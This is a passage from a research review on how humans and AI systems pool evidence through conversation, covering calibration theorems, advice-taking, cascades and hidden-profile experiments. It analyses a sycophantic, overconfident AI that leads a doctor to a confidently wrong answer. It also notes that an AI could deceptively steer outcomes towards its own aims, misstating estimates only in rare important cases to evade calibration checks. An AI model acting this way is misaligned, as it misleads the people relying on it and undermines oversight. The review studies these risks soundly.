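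Collina, Gupta and colleagues also prove that conversation can achieve something no statistical combination of first estimates can. In a medical version of their example, a blood-pressure monitor is off by a different amount for each patient. The AI has the readings, while the doctor knows only the size and direction of each error. Her first estimate is the same for every patient, because the monitor's error is unrelated to the patient's blood pressure, so no rule for combining first estimates can make use of hers. But once the AI has stated its estimate, she can work out the reading, subtract the error and state the true pressure. Her evidence is useless without the AI's, so the two are not substitutes, but the weak-learning condition for linear models still covers this case.

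The guarantee improves slowly as conversations get longer. For ideal reasoners and linear models, the largest possible shortfall against the best pooled model shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Later work has moved away from having agents talk until they agree. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), each agent learns only once and then passes its predictions through a network of agents, who may each see different facts.

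In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two parties who repeatedly name the action they think best. They construct problems in which the two immediately agree on a poor action. If the shortest fully successful protocol needs c bits, the agreed action may yield as little as 2^(−c/2) of the possible reward, or 1/32 when c is ten. The parties' first agreement may not last, because each can learn from the other's statement and change its mind. In some problems, waiting for lasting agreement takes exponentially more communication than sending all the evidence.

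Bedaywi and colleagues also show that the substitutes condition and the weak-learning condition each imply that a short and useful protocol exists, so the earlier guarantees apply only to problems that have one. The two-bit example meets neither condition but still has such a protocol, in which each side sends its bit. The researchers therefore give an algorithm that looks for a good protocol directly. It sorts each side's possible observations into a limited number of overlapping groups, and each side reports which groups its observation belongs to. A doctor using such a protocol might report that a rash is present instead of giving a probability of lupus. However, the algorithm requires the probability of every combination of observations as input, and nobody knows these probabilities for a doctor and a chatbot.

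### Miscalibrated and sycophantic partners

Developers could in principle make any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, using an efficient algorithm from Collina, Goel and colleagues. But the algorithm learns from revealed outcomes, and the number of days it needs grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³). For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion days, multiplied by a constant. The theorem also requires a combined measure of both sides' calibration errors to stay below ε²δ, which is only 0.001 here.

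There is no such algorithm for the doctor. If only the AI has conversation calibration, each of its replies is still, on average, at least as accurate as the doctor's statement before it. But her revisions can increase the error, so the final estimate may be no better than the AI's first one.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study what overconfidence and sycophancy do to such an exchange. One of their examples has three facts, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability that the answer is yes is

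0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the doctor knows the first and third facts, which are both +1, and the AI knows the second, which is −1. The probability given all three facts is 45 per cent, so the better answer is no.

| Speaker | Honest probabilities | Answers only | With a sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| AI | 55% | Yes | 72.5% |
| Doctor | 45% | Yes | 95% |

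If the doctor and the AI exchange honest probabilities, the AI can tell from the doctor's 70 per cent that the first fact is +1. It combines this with its own fact and reports 55 per cent. It would have reported 85 per cent if its own fact had been +1, so the doctor now knows all three facts and arrives at 45 per cent. If the two exchange only answers, the AI says yes in either case, and the doctor learns nothing from its answer. In this example, exchanging only answers leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

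For the last column, the AI's report follows the paper's formula for a distorted estimate,

report = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5),

where p is its honest estimate and q is what the doctor has just said. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and λ measures the pull towards the doctor's view. With c = 0.5 and λ = 1, the AI reports 72.5 per cent instead of 55. The doctor, who expects an honest 55 or 85, takes this for the nearer value, 85. She concludes that the second fact is +1 and becomes 95 per cent sure of an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

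She could avoid this if she knew how the AI distorts its estimates. The same distortion would have turned an honest estimate of 85 into 87.5, so she could still infer the AI's fact from a report of 72.5. Shi, Hussing and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past exchanges with known outcomes can recover the honest estimate, provided that different honest estimates still produce different reports. If a model only repeats the user's view, the honest estimate can't be recovered because it doesn't affect the report.

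They also tested the idea on pairs of language-model agents solving small mazes, with each agent seeing half of the squares. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and for the fourth it worked only slightly better. Adjusting the probabilities with a correction learned from 100 other mazes at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. Part of this gain had little to do with conveying uncertainty. The correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time, and a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

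### Hidden aims and the exchange of reasons

These theorems assume that both sides report their estimates honestly. Collina, Gupta and colleagues warn that a capable AI might deceptively steer the outcome towards its own aims, and they leave protocols that could withstand this to future research. Checking calibration against outcomes would expose an AI that routinely misstated its estimates, but would be much less likely to expose one that did so only in a few important cases. The check would be impossible for questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

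Real conversations contain reasons as well as estimates. Collina, Goel and colleagues leave reasons out because some evidence is hard to encode as input to a model, such as what a doctor may notice about how a patient reacts to touch. When people can put their evidence into words, one sentence can convey what no exchange of probabilities could in the two-bit example. But a reason can also persuade someone without containing any evidence, and the theorems don't rule this out.

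More text does not necessarily help AI agents either. When Shi, Hussing and colleagues let two of their models share full responses, including reasoning, instead of only probabilities, the success rate fell close to zero. One of the two, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it could see the whole map. The paper suggests that long or noisy messages are harder for the receiving model to use.

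## Experiments with human groups on anchoring, confidence and cascades

The theorems on exchanging estimates assume that each side knows how much to learn from what the other says. Psychologists and economists have tested how people actually respond to each other's answers, mostly in experiments with only human participants.

### How much weight people give to advice

In judge-advisor experiments where participants estimate a quantity before and after seeing advice, researchers measure the advisor's influence by the weight of advice:

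weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a participant gives to advice is 0 if she ignores it, 1 if she adopts it and 0.5 if she averages it with her own estimate. In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), someone first estimates 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38.

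The average weight people give to advice is lower in most experiments, at 0.2 to 0.3. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this tendency egocentric discounting, and *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006), a review of the field, counts it among the most robust findings. One explanation is that people know the thoughts behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. If so, advisors who can explain their estimates in conversation should get more weight.

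*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. Discounting distant advice is a reasonable defence against absurd suggestions, but it also reduces the effect of advice that would correct large errors.

People lose more accuracy by discounting advice when the advisor is more accurate than they are. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the variance of the error, and giving the advice a weight of only 0.3 still cuts it by 42 per cent. In the hospital-stay example with unrelated errors, a doctor who gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3 would have an error variance of 1.19, much better than her 2.25 alone but worse than the AI's 1.00.

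Very different behaviour can also produce an average weight of 0.3. Himmelstein and Budescu model each response as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. Suppose people decline 60 per cent of the time, adopt 20 per cent of the time and take the average in the remaining cases, which again gives a mean weight of 0.3. If their choice doesn't depend on who is right, the variance for two equally accurate people falls by only 10 per cent, because the two errors can cancel only when people compromise, which they rarely do.

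In six experiments with 3,411 participants, Milyavsky and Gvili, in *Advice taking vs combining opinions*, found that people discounted the same kind of estimate from another person much less when the researchers called it "advice" than when they called it an "opinion".

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, found that pairs who had reached a joint estimate gave less weight to outside estimates than people working alone did, because the pairs were more confident in their own. The pairs were no better at judging whose estimate was more accurate, and they would have done significantly better if they had given outside estimates as much weight as individuals did. A doctor and an AI that have agreed on an answer through discussion might likewise be harder for a third party to correct.

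### Seeing an answer before forming one's own

In anchoring experiments, participants see a number before they make any estimate. Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known one in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65.

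The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates differed by about 0.36 points for each point between the numbers. This measure differs slightly from the weight of advice, and the questions differ too, but a meaningless number seen first had at least as much influence as real advice usually has when it comes second.

The order of the two steps therefore affects which mistake is more likely. A doctor who answers first tends to stay too close to her own estimate, so she keeps more of her right answers but misses corrections. If she sees the AI's answer first, she tends to stay too close to that, and may never form the right answer she would have reached alone. (Physicians and language models can also anchor on each other.)

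Forming an opinion before seeing other people's answers can make the final judgment less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's estimates. Participants who could not form an opinion beforehand gave more accurate answers than those who could, because they weighted the others' estimates more evenly. However, they saw several people's estimates, whose errors could partly cancel out, which can't happen when someone sees only a single answer from an AI.

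People are also insensitive to how many others they hear from. According to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, participants in earlier experiments gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them. This wastes information when the opinions are independent, but it would do less harm if all eight came from people who had consulted the same source.

### When confidence helps a pair

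In a conversation, people can also consider how sure the other person is. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested this with a simple visual task in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010). Two people saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately said which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer.

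The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which is higher the smaller the person's perceptual errors are. In the model that best fitted the results, people communicate only their confidence, which is the contrast they perceived divided by the typical size of their own errors. The pair then follows whoever is more confident. This gives the pair a sensitivity of

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The √2 appears because everyone's confidence has random error of the same size, whatever their eyesight, and adding two such errors gives an error √2 times as large. If the two people could state the contrast they saw and its reliability separately, they could reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²). The table sets the better person's sensitivity at 1.

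| Weaker person's sensitivity | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing contrast and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

A pair that shares confidence beats its better member only if the weaker member has more than about 41 per cent of the better one's sensitivity. Below that, the weaker member is too often confident in a wrong judgment based on noise. A pair that shared full information would never do worse than its better member, but Bahrami and colleagues' pairs didn't perform as if they had shared it.

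In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar eyesight did significantly better than their better members. In the second, the researchers added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The pairs then had no reliable advantage over the better member, and most pairs did worse when the weaker member's sensitivity was less than 40% of the better member's. The participants did not know about the noise, which changed at random from trial to trial, so they could not learn whom to trust. People who know that one of them is much weaker might defer to the other.

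Two further experiments tested conversation and outcome feedback separately. In one, fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and learned the correct answer after every trial but could not talk, and they performed no better than the better member of each pair. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the correct answer, and they outperformed their better members.

### When confidence misleads

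*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found a similar gain without any conversation. Participants did the same visual task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them in the analysis, adjusted for differences in their general confidence, and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, against 67.8 per cent for the better member of each pair.

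The result reversed on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat used data from people who had judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Some of the pairs were chosen because they are misleading.

| Examples | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

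On the misleading examples, following the more confident person was worse than consistently following either member of the pair. Following confidence gained 3.4 points over the better member on ordinary examples and lost 6.7 points on misleading ones. At these rates, it is more accurate overall than following the better member as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading.

Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling considerations from a stock that most of them share, and feel confident when most of the sample points the same way. Confidence therefore indicates how popular an answer is, so it is a guide to accuracy only when the popular answer is right. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra.

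Koriat's pairs never met, so the experiment shows what would happen if confident people always prevailed. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants influenced one another anonymously, with little information about the other members. The groups' accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently and wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided.

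A pair could avoid the problem by following the less confident member on misleading questions, but it would have to recognise those questions. The Psychologist quotes Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asking whether any cues would make this possible in advance. The participants' own confidence can't be one of them, because on these questions higher confidence goes with the wrong answer.

### How agreement can stop people's evidence from counting

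People also become more confident when others agree with them, even if the agreement contains little new evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model in which this kind of agreement becomes worthless as evidence even though everyone is perfectly rational. In the model, people answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

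1. Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it.
2. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her answer. If his own evidence conflicts with it, the two cancel out, and we assume that he then follows his own.
3. Suppose Ann and Bob both said yes. Even if Carol's evidence says no, the evidence is two to one for yes, so she says yes.
4. Everyone later knows that Carol would have said yes in any case. They learn nothing from her answer, are in the same position as she was, and say yes too.

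This is an information cascade. If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol is in the position Ann was in. Each successive pair agrees on the right answer with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and on the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, so one sequence in five gets stuck on the wrong answer. If 100 people instead voted on their private evidence, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

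Bob helps the people after him by following his own evidence when it conflicts with Ann's. If he tossed a coin instead, his answer would reveal less, and the formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues implies a wrong cascade in two sequences out of seven. They describe a similar benefit from slight overconfidence, because someone who overrates her own evidence lets others see what she knows, though she may make more mistakes herself.

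Cascades are also fragile, because however many people have said yes, their answers reflect only two more pieces of evidence for yes than for no. If someone publicly reveals one piece of evidence for no, the next person who also has evidence for no will answer no. If people stated their evidence along with their answers from the start, a group of 100 would almost always find the right answer.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in a laboratory experiment. One urn contained two light balls and one dark, and the other contained two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and participants took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought they were drawing from. They earned money for a correct answer. When the early announcements favoured one urn, most sequences developed into cascades, some of them on the wrong urn.

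Other results suggest that people join cascades less readily than the model predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants reasoned as Bayesians and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did. This fits the finding that people discount advice. It also means that real groups may preserve more private evidence than a group of ideal reasoners who see only each other's answers.

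### When a whole group sees its members' estimates

Numerical estimates reveal more than yes-or-no answers, because even a small change in someone's evidence can change their number. But sharing estimates can still make a group less useful to anyone who relies on it. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 participants, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

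When participants saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together. The error of the group's average hardly changed, but people became more confident. A mathematical identity helps to explain what happened:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

For example, suppose the true answer is 100 and four people say 80, 100, 120 and 140. Their average is 110. In each round, everyone moves halfway to the average.

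| Estimates | Group's squared error | Variance | Individuals' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 95, 105, 115, 125 | 100 | 125 | 225 |
| 102.5, 107.5, 112.5, 117.5 | 100 | 31 | 131 |

Individuals become much more accurate, so they have some reason to feel more confident. But the group's average is no better, and someone who asks all four people for advice now gets similar estimates whose range doesn't contain the truth. In the groups Lorenz and colleagues studied, the true answer similarly moved from the middle of the estimates towards the edge.

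Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that influence can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where everyone had equal influence, a centralised network, where one person's estimate dominated, or a control group without influence. Participants gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. The group's average reliably became more accurate in decentralised networks, even as individual estimates converged, but was more likely to get worse in centralised ones.

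Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less, much as Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants gave less weight to advice. In the example, if the person who says 100 doesn't move and the others go halfway to 110, the new average is 108.75, which is closer to the truth. In a centralised network, the change in the average depends on the estimate of the person at the centre. The average rises to 125 if the other three move halfway towards the person who said 140, but falls to 105 if they move halfway towards the person who said 100.

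The two sets of results are compatible. Estimates converged in both experiments, and convergence alone does not change the average. The average improves if the people who resist influence are closer to the truth than the rest, and worsens if they are further away. Lorenz and colleagues did see a slight fall in the group's error, but they attribute it to the particular questions and the kind of average they showed participants.

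*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how first estimates are distributed. In the Swiss data, the true number of murders was 198, but a few enormous guesses raised the plain average to 838. Across all six questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21 per cent of the time. In a group like this, letting one person dominate could do less harm than giving everyone equal influence.

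Most conversations have no fixed network. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that informal discussion can work like a centralised network because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence.

### What changes when one party is an AI

A language model can be talkative and persuasive, and it can explain a wrong answer fluently and confidently as easily as a right one. A human colleague may hesitate when unsure, so the model's tone could be a worse guide than the colleague's to whether an answer is right.

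An extension of Bahrami and colleagues' formula shows when this matters. If an AI inflates its confidence by a factor k, the pair's sensitivity becomes

(s of the person + k × s of the AI) / √(1 + k²).

Suppose the person's sensitivity is 1 and the AI triples its confidence. If the two are equally good, the pair's sensitivity falls from 1.41 to 1.26, which is still better than either alone. If the AI is half as good as the person, the pair's sensitivity falls from 1.06 to 0.79, so the person would do better without the AI. If the AI is three times as good, the pair's sensitivity rises from 2.83 to 3.16, the highest value possible. The best multiplier k is the ratio of the AI's sensitivity to the person's. A confident tone is therefore most dangerous when it doesn't change between subjects where the AI is accurate and subjects where it isn't.

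Koriat's results also raise the concern that a human and an AI could both be most confident in the same wrong answers, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may share popular misconceptions. In that case, neither could use the other's confidence to notice the error. Asking the same source twice may not help much either. Koriat found that choosing the more confident of two answers brought less benefit when the same person had given both, a week apart, than when two people had, because one person's answers were much more alike.

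A single AI model can also advise millions of people, whereas human advisors differ from one another. The closest case in the cascade model is what Bikhchandani and colleagues call a fashion leader, someone whose evidence is slightly better than everyone else's. Suppose everyone first sees the answer of an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, while each person's own evidence is right 67 per cent of the time. Each person does best to follow the AI, so they are all right 70 per cent of the time, and their answers reveal none of their own evidence. Without the AI, the first two people to answer would each have been right 67 per cent of the time, but those who came much later would have been right 80 per cent of the time. An AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would make everyone more accurate, but they would all be wrong in the other 5 per cent of cases.

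Some courts have long dealt with a similar problem by changing the order of voting. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, judges voted from most junior to most senior, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some modern courts, such as those of the US Navy, do the same. An AI that advises many people could similarly collect at least some of their answers before showing them its own. The order of speaking matters in the same way for panels that judge debates between AI systems. Where nobody enforces such an order, people's tendency to give advice too little weight may partly compensate, because those who stick to their own evidence reveal it to others.

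## Experiments with human groups on sharing information

People in a conversation can state their evidence as well as their conclusions. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used tasks called hidden profiles to study how well groups do this. In these tasks, each member knows facts that the others don't, and the group can identify the right answer only by pooling them.

### How a hidden profile works

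In an example adapted from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), three people choose between options A and B. Of eleven equally strong facts, seven support A and four support B.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a₁, a₂, a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B |
| Bob | a₁, a₄, a₅ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B |
| Carol | a₁, a₆, a₇ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | B |
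| All three together | a₁ to a₇ | b₁ to b₄ | A |

The five shared facts favour B by three, and each person's two private facts favour A by two. Counting each fact once gives 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 in favour of A. A vote would be unanimous for B, the wrong option, because it counts the shared facts three times. Sharing even some of the private facts helps, because each one supports A by itself, unlike in the two-bit example, where neither fact meant anything without the other.

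Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, although the group together had all eight. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

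In some of these groups, the researchers distributed the facts so that most members would favour the same inferior candidate. Support for that candidate rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards, while support for the best candidate fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found a similar result in an experiment where three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for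 a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

### Why groups neglect unshared facts

Shared facts have more chances to come up. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent of the time. Ann lacks four of the facts for A and needs to hear at least two of them before she prefers it, which would happen only about one time in three. Groups also repeat shared facts more often once someone has mentioned them, according to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006).

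People also find shared facts more convincing, because others can corroborate them. Earlier experiments cited in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that information is more persuasive when other group members corroborate it. If Ann mentions b₁, Bob and Carol can confirm it, but nobody can confirm a₂. When a doctor and an AI talk and only one of them knows a fact, the other can't corroborate it, though they may be able to look it up. The experiments also found that people discount information that goes against their first preference.

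Finally, members defend the preference they arrived with. Stasser and Titus suggest that people more easily recall facts that support their preference, and that they expect each other to argue for their own choice. In 25 of their four-person groups, three members favoured the same candidate at the start, and 24 of those groups chose that candidate. Some groups hardly discuss the facts. One group in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment compared preferences, found that they matched and decided without mentioning any facts.

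According to *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people stick to a faulty first preference even when no group process pushes them towards it. Participants in that experiment were more likely to find the best option if they listed and sorted all the information about each option.

### Disagreement as a remedy

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, but did not find this. They had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, which did not reliably produce different preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people which of four candidates they preferred for a job as an airline pilot, then used their answers to form groups of three. Each group had to choose one candidate.

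| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Not all the same, nobody right | 46 | 26% |
| Not all the same, one person right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for the groups that agreed. Groups in which each of the three members wanted a different candidate mentioned more facts than groups in which one person disagreed with the other two (74 per cent compared with 67), but they were no more likely to choose the best candidate.

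The increase from 7 to 26 per cent suggests that a dissenter can help even when she is wrong, because the others have to re-examine the facts. With so few groups, the evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.04), and the benefit of one person being right is much clearer. If the same holds for a person and an AI, a sycophantic AI that adopts its user's first answer is harmful even when it has useful facts, because neither then has a reason to bring them up.

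These disagreements were real, but groups can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging consensus. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this improves decisions too, but caution that the improvement may come from the structure such techniques give the discussion rather than from the dissent itself.

### Arguments that people can check

Groups do much better on problems whose answer someone can demonstrate. In one such problem, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

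Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this problem to people online and then showed each person a written argument against their answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 per cent) changed their minds. None of the 19 who had understood the problem did, so in the terms used for human-AI pairs, there were many corrections and no corruptions.

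The arguments came from other participants and did not show how confident their writers were. People who had been more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. Trouche and colleagues also changed the problem so that "impossible to determine" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. These persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly to change their answer, so people were responding to the logic and not the wording.

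In another experiment, students solved the original problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had been right beforehand. All 11 reached the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the right answer even though every member had been wrong when working alone.

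Trouche and colleagues found no corruption, but they counted people as right only if they could also justify their answer, so the result doesn't extend to people who are right because of a hunch or a lucky guess. They also cite less encouraging work by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) on easy mathematical problems. The more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Another experiment they cite found that the only person with the right answer may not speak up if unsure of it.

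People often need to hear the argument for a correct answer before they accept it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Discussion and numerical estimates

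Discussion can also help with questions that nobody can settle by logic. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event for estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

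Navajas and colleagues' results are compatible with the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, in which seeing others' estimates made people's answers more alike without making their average much better. Navajas and colleagues' participants could give reasons, and the groups didn't hear one another, so one group's mistakes could still cancel out another's. The mistakes would cancel out less if every group consulted the same AI.

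For pairs, the benefit of discussion depends on the type of question and on whether each person writes down an estimate first. Minson, Mueller and Larrick, in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, compared pairs' joint estimates with the average of two separate ones. When the possible answers covered a very wide range, discussion was more accurate than averaging because it helped people catch huge errors. When the range had natural limits, as percentages do, discussion was about as accurate as averaging. In these pairs, both people had written down an estimate before talking. Pairs that skipped this step were much less accurate on both kinds of question because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

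### Discussion before a vote

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, tested how discussion affects judgments of political facts and politicians' claims. In groups of five, 250 participants decided by majority vote whether statements were true or false. Some groups could chat for up to three minutes before voting. The researchers classed statements as easy or hard by how often people's private beliefs had been right beforehand.

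| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Individual votes right, chat | Group right, no chat | Group right, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Chat made groups more accurate when their members were likely to be wrong and less accurate when they were likely to be right. Individual votes became more accurate in every row, but chat seems to have hurt some groups anyway because it also made members vote alike. If five people vote independently and each is right 77 per cent of the time, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, as in the groups without chat. Members who chatted were right 81 per cent of the time, so a majority of five independent votes would have been right 95 per cent of the time, but their groups were right only 83 per cent of the time.

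On hard statements, the loss of independence did no harm, because when individuals are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than a single person. Burdea and Woon call the split by difficulty exploratory because they could not know in advance which statements people would find hard.

A person who talks to an AI and then decides alone does not rely on a majority vote, so the individual votes are the closer comparison. Those improved by 4 to 11 points. The group figures matter more for a panel of doctors who each consult the same AI before voting.

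### Conditions for a useful exchange

These experiments suggest that a discussion corrects a mistake when three conditions hold:

1. One side knows something relevant that the other doesn't.
2. That side says it.
3. The other side can recognise that it is right.

Researchers can test each condition separately for a human and an AI. To find out whether the two have different knowledge, researchers can compare their answers before they interact, or estimate how much information each adds to what the other already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used the second method. In one of its analyses, the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the obtainable information, and people's own decisions contained about 15 per cent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 per cent,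 so they didn't use most of the useful information available to them.

A transcript shows whether anyone stated the knowledge. To test whether people recognize it as correct, researchers can use Trouche and colleagues' method of showing them an argument without saying who made it or how sure that person was. Wrong arguments are important to test too, because someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one can be talked out of a right answer as well as a wrong one. In a hidden profile, people can fail to recognize the best option even after the group has shared all the facts, if they give too much weight to the facts that support their first choice.

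### AI systems in hidden-profile groups

Two recent experiments added a language model to hidden-profile groups as a facilitator. The models could follow the conversation and prompt people to contribute, but they were not given the facts or the answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. GPT-4o facilitated some groups, a human facilitated others, and the rest had either a single written reminder to share information or no help. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and everyone contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. But 23 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of those without help and 30 per cent of those with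 a human facilitator. These differences in choosing the best city could be due to chance.

Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen by counting the good and bad points its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63 per cent of the groups with the model, so many groups had mentioned enough to find the right answer but didn't choose it. The groups' decisions were much more closely related to facts about the city everyone had favoured at the start than to facts about the best city.

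Córdova and colleagues obtained a better result with 138 groups of three, who chose between candidates for a university post. Their GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. It raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 33 to 57 per cent, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Only the groups that received public messages mentioned significantly more private facts about the best candidate.

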